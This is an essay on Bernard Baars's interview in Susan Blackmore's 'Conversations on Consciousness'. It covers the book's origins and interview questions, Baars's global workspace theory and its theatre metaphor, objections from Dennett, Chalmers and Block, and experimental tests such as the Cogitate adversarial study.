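# Bernard Baars's Interview in Susan Blackmore's "Conversations on Consciousness"

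## The book, its questions and the interview with Baars

Bernard Baars is a Dutch-born American psychologist who originated global workspace theory, which holds that a mental content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised unconscious processes at once. An interview with him is the first chapter of *Conversations on Consciousness* (2005) by Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist and writer. The book contains twenty interviews with twenty-one people, because the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland share a chapter. The other philosophers are Ned Block, David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Thomas Metzinger and John Searle. Francis Crick, Susan Greenfield, Christof Koch, Vilayanur Ramachandran and Francisco Varela came to the subject from biology and neuroscience, and Richard Gregory, Kevin O'Regan, Petra Stoerig, Max Velmans and Daniel Wegner came from psychology. The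 remaining three are the mathematician Roger Penrose, the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff and the lucid dream researcher Stephen LaBerge.

Consciousness, in the sense they were arguing about, is subjective experience, such as how the blue of the sky looks to someone. In *The mind boggles*, a newspaper article about making the book, Blackmore (2006) describes the mystery as one about two kinds of thing: brains, which anyone with the right instruments can measure, and experiences, which nobody else can get at directly. Chalmers gave the question of how and why physical processes come with subjective experience its usual name, the hard problem. He introduced the phrase in 1994 as a preliminary to the lecture he wanted to give, and contrasted the hard problem with the "easy problems" of explaining vision, memory, behaviour and so on. Bryant (2006), in *Conversations on Consciousness*, a student's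 commentary on the book, quotes Chalmers telling Blackmore in his interview that he thought he was "just stating the obvious".

### A radio programme that never went out

The book started as a proposal for a BBC radio programme. In the introduction to the German edition, *Gespräche über Bewußtsein*, Blackmore (2012) describes preparing in the spring of 2000 for "Toward a Science of Consciousness", a conference in Tucson, Arizona. She had been to an earlier one in 1996 and had liked its mixture of neuroscientists, philosophers and spiritual seekers, so she asked John Byrne, a producer at BBC Bristol, whether they could make a programme about consciousness for Radio 4. The proposal failed late in the BBC's selection process, but Byrne still lent her professional recording equipment. She recorded people between talks, early in the morning or late at night, in hotel rooms and in the desert. She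 continued at the next two Tucson conferences and at two meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, in Brussels and Antwerp.

Blackmore tells the story a little differently in the newspaper article. She says she gave up a university job to write a textbook, read everything she could for several years, ended up "even more baffled", and decided to ask the experts face to face. The two accounts are compatible, since the textbook came out in 2003, while she was still recording the interviews.

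Turning the tapes into a book was harder than Blackmore had expected. She wanted to stay as close as possible to what people had said, and for consistency that had to include her own questions, some of which were so clumsy that they appalled her. Several interviewees disliked what they had said and wanted to rewrite their parts in the style of a philosophy lecture or a neuroscience textbook. Blackmore resisted because she found the spoken versions livelier and bolder. This led to some unpleasant arguments and a few compromises that she would rather have avoided. She declines to name the people involved, and warns readers who try to guess that they will be wrong.

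In *Consciousness*, a review from March 2006, Clark describes the interviews as "transcribed nearly verbatim", so the printed text is not an exact record. Readers can't tell whether Baars was among those who asked for changes. Three of the original recordings later came out as podcasts, those with Crick, Ramachandran and Dennett, but not the one with Baars.

The choice of people depended on who happened to be at the conferences, and Blackmore apologises for the gaps. After she interviewed Koch in Tucson in April 2004, he asked why she had left out Crick, his long-time collaborator. She had not wanted to bother Crick, who was 88 and ill. Koch arranged an interview, which turned out to be Crick's last.

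She also struggled with the order of the interviews. Grouping people by theme proved confusing, and so did trying to decide who had put an important idea most simply. Friends suggested sorting them by age, which would have put Chalmers and the hard problem at one end of the book and Crick at the other. In the end she reluctantly chose alphabetical order, so Baars comes first because of his surname, not because of any judgement about his theory.

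### The questions

Blackmore opened every conversation with a version of the question "What is the problem?" She wanted to know why people treat consciousness as something special, or as a different sort of problem from the rest of science and philosophy. In the Searle interview, which a Slovak journal printed in translation as Blackmore and Searle's *Rozhovory o vedomí*, she begins by remarking that something about consciousness kept it out of psychology for a long time, and asks what makes it so exceptional. Most people replied with some form of the mind-body problem. She also asked how they had come to the subject and what their theories meant. She had always found some of these theories very difficult and others silly.

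Blackmore asked everybody about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that behaves and functions exactly like a person but has no experience. Her example is a Zombie-Sue who looks like her, talks like her, and discusses her private feelings just as she does, but is completely dark inside. Since anyone can imagine a zombie, she asked whether the interviewee believed that one could really exist. A "yes" means that consciousness is separable from the brain and what the brain does, so it is reasonable to wonder why people have it at all when they might have evolved without it. If the answer is "no", she thinks that question makes no sense.

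The zombie question bears most directly on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. The blog post *The Zombic Hunch and the Limits of Thought Experiments* (2006) illustrates the view with pain. For a functionalist, pain is whatever internal state is caused by bodily damage and makes the creature say "ouch" and rub the sore spot. A lobster could be in that state with different nerve fibres, and in principle so could a machine. A functionalist ought therefore to rule zombies out, because on this view a being that does everything a conscious person does would also be conscious. Blackmore noticed that even functionalists sometimes talk as if zombies were possible.

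"Do you believe you have free will?" was the question that divided the interviewees most and gave them the most trouble. Blackmore wanted to know whether they themselves believed they had it and what difference that made to their lives, not to hear a lecture on the history of the debate. She also asked how studying consciousness had changed them. Stoerig correctly guessed that Blackmore was curious whether it had made them more conscious.

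Blackmore asked about life after death partly for fun. She had long been interested in how well belief in it holds up, especially in the United States, where surveys in 1991 put it at 55 per cent, against about 25 per cent in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands. Gourley's *BOOK REVIEW*, a reader's account of the book, lists the afterlife among the questions that every interviewee got. Blackmore says that she asked some of them about it, and her account is presumably the correct one.

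Neither Blackmore's introduction nor Gourley's list includes a standard question about conscious machines, but the subject came up with both Searle and O'Regan. Searle's discussion of zombies led to it, because his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, is an argument about computers. O'Regan raised it when discussing life after death, predicting that people will one day upload their personalities to computers. Nothing in Blackmore's introduction indicates that she asked Baars about machines, so readers who want his view will need to look first at what he published elsewhere.

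### Where Blackmore stood

Blackmore was not a neutral interviewer. She had decided long before that free will must be an illusion, then trained herself over years to stop believing in it. With enough practice, she reports, it becomes obvious that everything the body does follows from earlier events acting on a complicated system, and the feeling of making free conscious choices fades. She expected other people who had thought hard about consciousness to have gone through the same change, and was surprised that almost none had.

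Her view of the self is similar, though the practice has been less successful there. She concluded long ago that there is no lasting self, either in experience or in the brain. Her sense of being someone who has the experiences sometimes disappears, but it usually comes back quickly.

She also rejects dualism, the idea that mind and body are two separate things. She thinks that other people who reject it keep reintroducing it through their choice of verbs. Saying that the brain "generates" consciousness, for example, makes consciousness sound like a product separate from the brain. She challenged Greenfield and Gregory when they talked this way. Twenty years later, in *Conversation with Susan Blackmore*, Sobrado (2025) asked her why she has always objected to saying that consciousness arises from the brain.

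On the hard problem, Blackmore sides with Dennett, who denies that there is a separate problem. "I'm with Dan all the way," she told The Psychologist, adding that Chalmers had done everyone a service by drawing the distinction because it forces people to think. She still thinks there is something to explain. Clark reads her as a realist about qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of a rose, whose existence Dennett denies. The two descriptions may not both be quite right, but her introduction gives some support to each, since she distrusts the way people set up the problem and admits that it puzzles her.

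### What reviewers thought the format could do

Blackmore's website has a page of review extracts, *Reviews of Conversations on Consciousness*. Adina Roskies, in *Nature*, compared the book to speed dating and liked how the interviewees' quirks come through. In a longer extract from the same review, printed by the bookseller Powell's, she credits the book with giving "a very brief survey" of the positions in the field and says Blackmore's follow-up questions keep the interviews from becoming repetitive. Ephraim Glick, in *EMBO Reports*, thought it a casual and accessible introduction that goes into detail on few topics. He found it remarkable that people in the field don't agree on what needs explaining, and asking them all the same question can show this rather well. Shannon Vallor, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, valued the book as a view of the interviewees' convictions and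 concerns, including personal ones, but wished Blackmore had argued with them more often.

Blackmore chose these extracts for her own site, so they are likely to be favorable. The Publishers Weekly reviewer was more critical, finding the conversations "fascinating raw material" but arguing that twenty transcripts in alphabetical order don't make a coherent presentation, and that the question-and-answer form keeps Blackmore returning to a handful of issues.

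I would be surprised if any interview could escape Glick's complaint about detail.

 Baars's chapter runs to thirteen pages, and the experimental evidence for his theory fills books.

### Baars and his chapter

Baars came to the study of consciousness from research on speech. His family moved from Amsterdam to California when he was about twelve, and he trained there as a psychologist of language. *Consciousness in cognitive neuroscience*, his autobiographical sketch from about 1997, describes fifteen years of experiments on speech, with a dozen methods for inducing slips of the tongue in the laboratory. A slip is something a speaker says without meaning to, and often notices only afterwards, so studying slips leads easily to the question of what conscious control adds.

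Baars began work on the theory in about 1980. *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (Baars, 1988) sets it out in scientific detail, and *In the Theater of Consciousness* (1997) presents it to a wider audience. His method, which he calls contrastive analysis, is to compare closely matched conscious and unconscious processes and look for what differs. He started from it again when Ramsøy asked him what he meant by a global workspace in *Global Workspace Theory* (2005), an interview from the same year as Blackmore's book. In *Playing to the gallery?* (1997), the Times Higher Education reviewer of the popular book called its starting point "highly plausible" but complained that the evidence soon gives way to the metaphor of the theatre.

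By the time Blackmore interviewed him, Baars had also helped make the field respectable. He co-founded and edited the journal *Consciousness and Cognition*, and he was the founding president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, at whose Brussels and Antwerp meetings Blackmore recorded interviews. In 2000 he moved from the Wright Institute in Berkeley to the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego.

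Blackmore does not say in her introduction where or when she recorded Baars. It could have been at Tucson, at one of his own society's meetings, or in San Diego, where she went for a conference a few days after interviewing Koch. The dates she does give run from the spring of 2000 to the spring of 2004.

Baars's chapter is titled "Consciousness is a real working theatre", according to Oxford University Press's press release for *Conversations on Consciousness*. Several other titles are plainly in the interviewee's voice (Block's is "I'm trying to refute functionalism"), so this one is probably Baars's phrase. The word "real" looks like a reply to Dennett, who uses the name "Cartesian theatre" for the mistaken idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. Baars's chapter starts on page 11 and Block's on page 24, according to Hong Kong Shue Yan University's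 catalogue record for the book (Blackmore, 2006). Bryant, summing up the book's theories, credits Baars with the idea of consciousness as "a spotlight in a crowded theater".

Blackmore's introduction reports that Baars answered the opening question by describing the problem as the difference between conscious and unconscious knowledge, which he meant to solve with global workspace theory. Blackmore groups this answer with similar contrasts that Penrose, Block and Koch drew, and admits that all of them made her uneasy. She grants that the contrast is natural, since she is aware of the tree outside her window but not of her visual cortex picking out its edges. But if some brain activity produces experience and the rest does not, we have to explain both how a physical brain could produce experience at all and why only part of its activity does so. She calls this a magic difference, and thinks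 it leads straight back to the hard problem. The alternative she mentions is that all of the brain's activity is involved, but people for some reason only ever report the trees and the ideas, not the neurons.

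## Consciousness as a working theatre

Baars explained to Blackmore how conscious and unconscious knowledge differ by using the metaphor of a theatre, which he traced back to Plato in the West and the Vedanta scriptures in the East. He compared what is conscious to the part of a stage lit by a spotlight. Everything else in the theatre is unconscious. The audience stands for the parts of the brain that get information from consciousness, while people behind the scenes, such as the director and the playwright, shape what appears in the light. Baars called the metaphor very simple but quite useful.

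*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) describes the mechanisms behind the theatre metaphor. The journal article has almost the same title as Baars's popular book of that year.

### One word, conscious and then not

Baars's method, contrastive analysis, is based on the principle that researchers can study something only if they can compare cases where it is present with cases where it is absent. Air pressure and gravity once looked like constants, and physics advanced when people learned to treat them as variables. Baars wants to treat consciousness as a variable too.

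Baars's simplest experiment needs no equipment. Someone says a word silently and then lets it fade. For about ten seconds they can still recall it accurately, so the brain must have kept it in some form. Because the word was in memory throughout, first consciously and then unconsciously, Baars can ask what difference consciousness made.

The match isn't perfect, because a person who is conscious of a word in this way is also rehearsing it, and the rehearsal could explain some of the difference. Baars relies on dozens of such pairs, from perception, memory, language and the control of action, and he requires a theory of consciousness to account for all of them.

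Baars sees a puzzle in these pairs. Consciousness is narrow. People can hold about seven unrelated items in mind, or about four if they can't rehearse them, which is fewer than a cheap calculator can hold. The unconscious brain does an enormous number of things at once. Yet consciousness seems able to reach almost anything in the brain. In one kind of experiment, researchers let a person hear the electrical activity of one of their spinal motor neurons over headphones. Within half an hour, people learn to play drumrolls on the neuron without knowing how they do it. Baars thinks the brain gets this wide reach in return for the narrowness of consciousness.

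### How a content reaches the audience

Baars took the theory's design from computer models of problem-solving, as he explains in *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (2005). He pictures the brain as a large collection of specialists that all work at the same time without detailed instructions from a command centre. For example, one group of neurons analyses shapes and another maintains body temperature.

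Some specialists have something to put on the stage, such as a sound, a memory or a plan, and they compete because there is so little room. The stage corresponds to working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds while a person uses them. Attention is the spotlight, and it leaves most of the stage dark at any moment. People can sometimes direct it, but it often moves without their choosing. Only what it lights up is strictly conscious, although Baars allows for a fringe of vaguely conscious events around it. The brain then broadcasts the lit content to the whole audience of specialists at once, and each uses what it can.

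One of Baars's everyday examples is the question "What is your mother's maiden name?" Suppose somebody asks it across a dinner table while a neighbour is telling a story. People who hear two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one, so the question and the story compete. If the question wins, the listener becomes conscious of it and the brain broadcasts it to its specialists. Those that keep the listener upright don't use it, but those with information about the listener's mother start work without the listener noticing any search. After a short pause the name comes to mind, which Baars compares to a member of the audience climbing on to the stage to announce the answer. Because the name is now conscious, other specialists can use it, including the ones that move the tongue and lips.

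Baars calls the people behind the scenes contexts, meaning unconscious systems that shape a conscious content. In his word-pair demonstration, readers take "set" to mean part of a match after "tennis" and a collection after "tools", without noticing themselves choosing. The word "tennis" was itself conscious a moment earlier, so a content can leave the spotlight and still influence the show from backstage. Baars puts the director backstage too, because people rarely have much access to the reasons for what they do and often guess wrongly when pressed.

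### Dennett's objection to the theatre

Dennett was bound to be suspicious of the theatre metaphor. An inner observer in a Cartesian theatre doesn't explain consciousness, because the observer would have to be conscious of the show, and we would then have to explain the observer's consciousness.

Baars agrees that such a theatre makes no sense. He writes that there is no single point in the brain where everything comes together, and that no scientist today proposes one. He similarly told Blackmore, "You don't have a little self sitting in the theatre." The audience in his theatre is a crowd of unconscious specialists. Each just receives a message and acts on it, without enjoying the performance. He calls this a working theatre because it does some work.

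That almost gets rid of the inner observer, but Baars also thinks consciousness requires access by a "self system". He connects this with research on split-brain patients, who have had surgery to disconnect their two hemispheres. A system in the left frontal cortex, the "narrative interpreter", takes in conscious information, comments on it and acts on it. This necessary observing self sounds rather like the little self that Baars says doesn't exist.

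Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, allows theorists to fill the brain with little agents, as long as each is stupider than the person they make up and machines could replace the simplest. By this standard, Baars's interpreter is acceptable if it is one more specialist with a limited job, but it brings back the Cartesian theatre if it is what turns a broadcast into an experience.

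Another part of Dennett's complaint applies even if the theatre has no inner audience. He calls people Cartesian materialists if they have given up the soul but still believe in a boundary somewhere in the brain that contents must cross to become conscious. In *A very special user illusion*, her obituary of Dennett, Blackmore (2024) reports that she still writes "CM" amazingly often in the margins of books about consciousness. Baars's spotlight looks like such a boundary, since he counts only what is inside it as strictly conscious.

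*Global workspace or pandemonium?* argues that Dennett and Baars have no real quarrel. Both offer metaphors, and they differ mainly over how closely consciousness resembles a theatre and whether the comparison misleads more than it helps. This seems right about the observer, but whether it is right about the boundary depends on what Baars thinks happens to a content when it enters the spotlight.

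### What Dennett accepted

By 2001 Dennett was willing to endorse a workspace model. He wrote that theorists were converging on one from different directions, and noted that Baars had already described a "gathering consensus" in 1988. Dennett discussed the global neuronal workspace model of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in which neurons with long-distance connections make information available to memory, evaluation and deliberate action.

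Dennett attached the condition that global availability is, "all by itself, a conscious state", and not the cause of some further event in which consciousness arises. He calls this the hardest part of the thesis to accept, and he thinks that people who resist it are giving up just when they have nearly succeeded.

Dennett compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim has written a remarkable first novel. On Tuesday his picture is ready for the cover of *Time*, and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and people everywhere can think of nothing else for a month. Jim isn't famous that week, although everything that normally leads to fame was in place, and he has no special quality that other unknown people lack. Fame consists of its normal effects, and Dennett thinks consciousness does too. He therefore finds the idea that a content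 could be conscious for a few milliseconds with none of those effects incoherent. Block disagrees because he thinks experience and availability can occur separately.

Baars's own wording is hard to reconcile with Dennett's reading. He writes repeatedly that consciousness *creates* access, which makes consciousness the cause of the broadcast. Dennett warns against treating it as the effect, but both versions separate consciousness from the broadcast, and Dennett thinks they are the same thing. Baars also says only that global access "may be a necessary condition" for consciousness, and that nobody yet knows what would be sufficient. He lists five more conditions that he finds plausible, including that the self system has access to the content and that the content is informative, in the sense of demanding some adaptation from the nervous system. He would hardly need this list if he thought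 consciousness simply was global access. "Creates" may just be a loose choice of verb, but Dennett accepted a stricter theory than the one Baars had published.

### The magic difference

Blackmore has a more basic doubt, about the contrast that Baars started from. Blackmore (2012), in *Turning on the light to see how the darkness looks*, develops the worry about a "magic difference" that she had raised in her introduction to the interviews. Applied to Baars, the argument goes roughly like this:

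1. If some brain processes are conscious and others are not, something must make the difference.
2. All these processes consist of the same kinds of events. Electrical pulses travel along nerve fibres, chemicals cross the gaps between cells, and cells add up their inputs.
3. Broadcasting a content involves more events of these kinds, in more places.
4. Baars does not explain why reaching more places should give a process an experience that it would otherwise lack.

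If the argument works, Baars has only moved the hard problem from the whole brain to the part of its activity that gets broadcast. Blackmore proposes to solve this by denying any such division between conscious and unconscious events, and she admits that this may sound mad.

Blackmore therefore thinks contrastive analysis is a serious mistake, although she grants that neuroscientists have learned a lot from such comparisons. For example, when someone looks at an ambiguous picture and it flips from one interpretation to the other, activity changes in the higher visual areas but not in the early ones. She thinks this shows where the brain does the processing that leads to a verbal report, but doubts that it shows anything about consciousness.

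Blackmore's positive case comes from introspection. Whenever she asks herself whether she is conscious now, the answer is yes, and she seems to find a single self with a single stream of experiences. When she looks back at the immediate past, she finds several threads of different lengths, with no self uniting them and no clear boundary between what was conscious and what wasn't. She suspects that asking the question produces the unity and, borrowing a comparison from O'Regan, likens it to opening the fridge to see whether the light is always on. She has practised Zen for years and knows that beliefs and expectations can mislead people who introspect. Even so, her introspection is weak evidence for rejecting a distinction that most of the field relies on.

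Baars's best reply is to adopt Dennett's reading and say that premise 2 doesn't matter. Famous and obscure people consist of the same kinds of cells. They differ in what goes on around them, and nobody thinks that difference is magic. In the same way, a content that reaches memory, speech and planning differs from one that dies out in the visual cortex, even though both consist of pulses and chemicals. On this view, no experience gets added to the broadcast, so the thing to be explained in premise 4 doesn't happen.

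Blackmore knows this reading and prefers it. In the obituary she suggests that it explains why Dennett was keener on global workspace theory than she had expected. But she thinks that anyone who adopts it must stop dividing brain processes into conscious and unconscious ones, which doesn't seem to follow. Fame consists only of its effects, yet some people are famous and most are not. Dennett wrote in 2001 that the competition between contents has thresholds, which best explain the intuitive difference between conscious and unconscious events. His reading does rule out any extra ingredient, and probably any exact instant at which a content becomes conscious.

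So Baars could keep his matched pairs, but he would have to stop saying that consciousness creates access and describe his method as comparing contents that have wide effects in the brain with similar contents that don't. Chalmers would answer that this description leaves out the experience.

### Masked words and the Cogitate experiment

Whether conscious contents spread more widely through the brain than unconscious ones is an empirical question. Baars reviewed the evidence in 2002, and one of the main studies he cited was a brain-imaging experiment by Dehaene and colleagues. They showed words to 15 people in a scanner. Some words were plainly visible. Others were masked, meaning that they appeared briefly and were immediately followed by another image, so the participants couldn't report them. The masked words activated mainly the visual cortex. The visible words activated it more strongly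 and also activated large areas of the parietal and frontal cortex. In one region on the underside of the left hemisphere, the response to visible words was 12 times as strong as the response to masked words.

Baars had predicted this, but people can also think about, remember and report a visible word, and some of the extra activity may come from that. This confound is a bigger problem for anyone trying to find the experience itself than for Dennett, who counts such effects as part of what consciousness is.

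Baars also cited recordings from macaque monkeys by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues. They showed each eye a different image, which makes perception alternate between the two even though the images stay constant. In the early visual cortex, 12 to 20 per cent of cells responded to an image whether or not the monkey was seeing it. In the areas that recognise objects, 90 per cent of cells responded to the image the monkey saw and none to the other. This difference is within the visual system, so it doesn't by itself show a broadcast to the rest of the brain.

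In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a much larger test, which compared the neuronal workspace with a rival, integrated information theory. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised this rival theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. The results appear in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Dehaene, Tononi and two of Blackmore's interviewees, Chalmers and Koch. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing.

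The consortium tested 256 people, using functional MRI, magnetic recordings from outside the head and electrodes inside the skull. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, each method was used with different people, but the procedure was the same. Participants looked at clearly visible images that stayed on the screen for varying lengths of time. The researchers could therefore examine whether brain activity tracked an experience as it began, continued and ended, rather than compare seen and unseen versions of the same thing, as in Baars's contrastive analysis.

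The workspace theorists expected "ignition", a sudden burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex, both when an image appeared and when it vanished, because the content of consciousness changes each time. Supporters of integrated information theory expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper about the limits of the measurements used in such tests, summarises the results. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared, but did not ignite when they vanished. Poor measurement can't easily explain this, since other parts of the brain responded when the images vanished, and the same prefrontal sites had responded when they appeared. The tests didn't find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex either.

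The consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a failed prediction counts against a research programme but does not refute it outright. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2025), which led the work, said the results challenge core assumptions of both theories. Each side has published its own interpretation. Integrated information theorists count two of their three predictions as confirmed: that the content of an experience is easiest to read from the back of the cortex, and that activity there lasts as long as the image does.

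The missing ignition is a bigger problem for Dehaene's version of the workspace than for Baars's. Dehaene gives the frontal cortex a central role. In 1997 Baars placed the stage mainly in the sensory areas, with the rest of the brain as its audience, and in 2002 he still called the brain mechanisms of broadcasting unclear. His version is safer partly because he had committed himself to less. But he would presumably still expect a change on the stage to be broadcast to the frontal part of the audience, so the result is a problem for him too. He could point to his condition that conscious contents must be informative, and say that the disappearance of a picture nobody needs carries little information. He would have to show this independently, because otherwise he could use the condition to explain away almost any failed prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated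 information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the same two theories in mice and non-human primates, which should provide more data.

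## The hard problem and zombies

Blackmore's introduction doesn't include Baars's answer to her zombie question. The best guide to what he thought about zombies and the hard problem is his 1996 reply to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers had set out the hard problem there a year earlier, and 26 commentaries followed. Ten of Blackmore's twenty-one interviewees, including Chalmers, had already taken part in that exchange.

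### What Chalmers thought the theory left out

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, argues roughly like this:

1. To explain an ability, such as telling colours apart or reporting a thought, it is enough to find a mechanism that performs it.
2. Cognitive science and neuroscience describe mechanisms, so in principle they can explain all such abilities.
3. Once they have done so, we can still sensibly ask why exercising these abilities comes with experience.
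4. So an explanation of the abilities is not yet an explanation of experience.

The "easy" problems are the ones in premise 1. They may take a century or two of difficult work, but we know what a solution would look like.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Chalmers defends by comparing experience with genes. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". But a person can accept an account of how the brain distinguishes and reports colours, and still ask why it experiences them, without misunderstanding anything.

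Chalmers used Baars's theory as one of two test cases. The other was Crick and Koch's proposal that consciousness depends on neurons oscillating 35 to 75 times a second. He grants that the workspace may explain why some information is widely accessible and why people can report it. He even allows, for the sake of argument, that the contents of experience are exactly the contents of the workspace. But he argues that nothing in the theory explains why information in the workspace should be experienced. Baars could answer that the information is experienced because it is globally accessible, but he would then need to explain why global accessibility gives rise to experience.

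More detail about the broadcast wouldn't help with this. Chalmers otherwise finds the theory promising as an account of "awareness", his word for the functional side of consciousness.

### Baars's replies

Baars (1996), in *Understanding Subjectivity*, answers that the problem is hard because philosophers have chosen an impossible standard, which he calls observer empathy and traces to Thomas Nagel's question "What is it like to be a bat?" By this standard, nobody can know that another creature is conscious without somehow sharing its experience. Doctors don't apply this standard. A neurologist examining someone with a head injury checks the brain's waking rhythms and whether the patient answers questions, reacts to sudden changes, and knows the time and place. Doctors make life-or-death decisions based on these signs.

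This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that science can tell who is conscious, but Chalmers doesn't. He quotes Nagel to identify what he wants explained, not to provide a test for it. A neurologist could correctly judge which patients are conscious without knowing why any of them has experiences.

Baars also wants to return to an older meaning of "subjectivity", which Kant and William James connected with a self that has the experiences. He thinks brain research can study such a self. To avoid bringing back a little self inside the head, he treats observers as pattern recognisers, which are plentiful in the brain. But recognising patterns is an ability, so this turns subjectivity into another easy problem and leaves Chalmers's question unanswered.

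Baars is more convincing when he argues that the easy and hard problems can't be as separate as Chalmers makes them. A robot can tell the letter "p" from "q", "b" and "d", apparently without experience, and many philosophers conclude that the task doesn't require consciousness. Baars points out that people become much worse at it when distraction, boredom or fatigue makes them less clearly conscious of the "p". Similarly, anyone who tries to keep the numbers 92, 14 and 6 in mind while reading will lose the meaning of the sentences. Psychologists can describe this as competition for a small working memory, and the reader can also feel it happen.

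These examples make it hard to believe that experience does nothing in human beings. But Baars says that discrimination requires consciousness "at least in creatures we believe to be conscious", and that restriction concedes a good deal. Chalmers accepts that experience and function are closely linked in people, and allows that experience may turn out to have an important cognitive role, but he asks why the link exists.

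The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the same objection to Baars directly. *Unfelt Feelings (and Unexplained Correlations)* (Harnad, 2018) reproduces an exchange in which Baars lists things the brain does unconsciously, including storing memories that nobody is recalling, handling the unused meanings of ambiguous words, and everything the cerebellum does. Baars calls the evidence "simply enormous". Harnad accepts all of this evidence about unconscious functions, but he is asking about the conscious ones. He suggests replacing "conscious" with "felt", and argues that there would be no hard problem if every brain function were unfelt. Some are felt, however, and Harnad says Baars has only a correlation until he explains how and why.

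Baars's favourite comparison is with vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special life force. In 1996 he wrote that making such a force the standard for life would have delayed molecular biology. He told Ramsøy in 2005 that the debate about vitalism had been "wasted effort" and real progress came from people who studied peas and fruit flies.

Dennett also made this comparison with vitalism, and Chalmers (1997) had already answered it in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*. The vitalists wanted to know how a mere physical system could reproduce, adapt and organise itself. These are all functions, so biologists could answer by finding the mechanisms. Nobody was asking why life accompanied the functions. The defeat of vitalism is therefore a good reason to expect science to explain what the brain does, but no reason to think there is nothing else to explain. Baars repeated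 the comparison to Ramsøy without addressing this difference.

### Block's distinction

Block distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". Information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In an interview with Neil Manson for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Block says that by calling consciousness a "mongrel concept" he means that the concept itself is mixed, not just the things it applies to. Global workspace theory looks like a theory of access, so if either access or experience can occur without the other, Baars has explained access rather than experience.

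People with blindsight seem to use visual information without experiencing it. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly about objects there far more often than chance. In *State of the Art*, Blackmore gives the functionalist's answer, which is that someone with blindsight doesn't behave like a normally sighted person and has "only vestigial abilities and a damaged experience to match".

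Baars can also say that a blindsight patient doesn't spontaneously reach for the unseen object or mention it, so the information hasn't had the effects of a normal broadcast. Both access and experience are missing or reduced, as his theory would predict. Block agrees that ordinary blindsight isn't enough. He asks us to imagine a patient who no longer needs prompting and simply knows what is there, with no visual experience of it. That would be access without experience, but Block doesn't claim that any such patient exists.

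Block's example of experience without access is more ordinary. Someone deep in conversation notices at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. He thinks they experienced the sound all along but only gained access to it at noon.

Baars doesn't discuss Block's distinction in his 1996 reply to Chalmers, but his standards for evidence suggest how he could respond. In 1997 he wrote that people can report conscious contents very accurately if they do so immediately, without distraction, and in a way that an observer can check. The person in the conversation was distracted and reported the drill late, so the case wouldn't be good evidence for an experience without access. Baars could also place the noise in the fringe of vaguely conscious events around the spotlight, where it would be slightly experienced and slightly accessible.

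Block could fairly object that these standards decide the matter in advance. A researcher who only trusts experiences that people can report will never find one that they can't. Baars could reply that without reports nobody can tell whether the experience occurred. This leaves Block with a serious problem of evidence, but it doesn't show that access and experience are the same thing.

### Could a zombie really exist?

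Dennett uses the term "zombic hunch" for the temptation to take imagined zombies seriously. Blackmore asked interviewees whether a zombie could really exist, hoping to distinguish those who had simply given in to the hunch from those who would defend it.

Being able to imagine something is weak evidence that it is possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but there couldn't be any. Some materialists say the same about zombies. They accept that experience needs further explanation, but think it is identical to some physical process, as water is to H2O. Chalmers calls them type-B materialists. Type-A materialists, such as Dennett, think there is nothing left to explain once the functions are explained. Chalmers doesn't think the comparison with water helps type-B materialists, because anyone who knew all the physical facts and understood the word "water" could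 work out that water is H2O. He thinks nobody could work out in this way that a brain process is an experience, so the identity is an extra assumption.

"Could a zombie exist?" can mean either "Is a zombie logically possible?" or "Do the laws of nature allow one?" Chalmers thinks a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is logically possible. But he also proposes laws of nature that tie experience to how a system is organised, so he wouldn't expect to meet a zombie in this world. An interviewee might therefore answer "no" to Blackmore without agreeing that consciousness is nothing more than what the brain does.

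Baars's theory rules out a zombie that broadcasts if being conscious of something is the same as the brain's broadcasting it, because anything that broadcasts as a person does would then be conscious. If broadcasting only causes experience, results from it or regularly accompanies it, we can ask why the two go together, and the hard problem remains.

The end of Baars's 1996 paper supports the first option. Baars asks whether the consciousness that people report is the real thing, and replies, "What else would it be? A clever imitation?" A clever imitation of consciousness is more or less what a zombie has. He adds that nature doesn't usually make one phenomenon for real functioning and a mirror image "just for a private show". He concludes that the easy and hard parts of the mind are "merely two different aspects of the same thing".

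Baars rejects zombies here, but not clearly on functionalist grounds. His claim about what nature usually does concerns only this world, where Chalmers doesn't expect zombies either. His talk of two aspects is also close to Chalmers's suggestion that information has a physical and an experiential aspect, although Chalmers thinks a basic law connects them. Earlier in the same paper, Baars says that there must be causal interactions between the hard and easy problems. It is difficult to see how they could interact if they were one thing under two descriptions.

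Baars's 1997 statement that broadcasting may be only a necessary condition for consciousness doesn't decide the question. It allows for something that broadcasts but isn't conscious because it lacks, say, a self system. But this wouldn't be a zombie, because a zombie lacks only experience.

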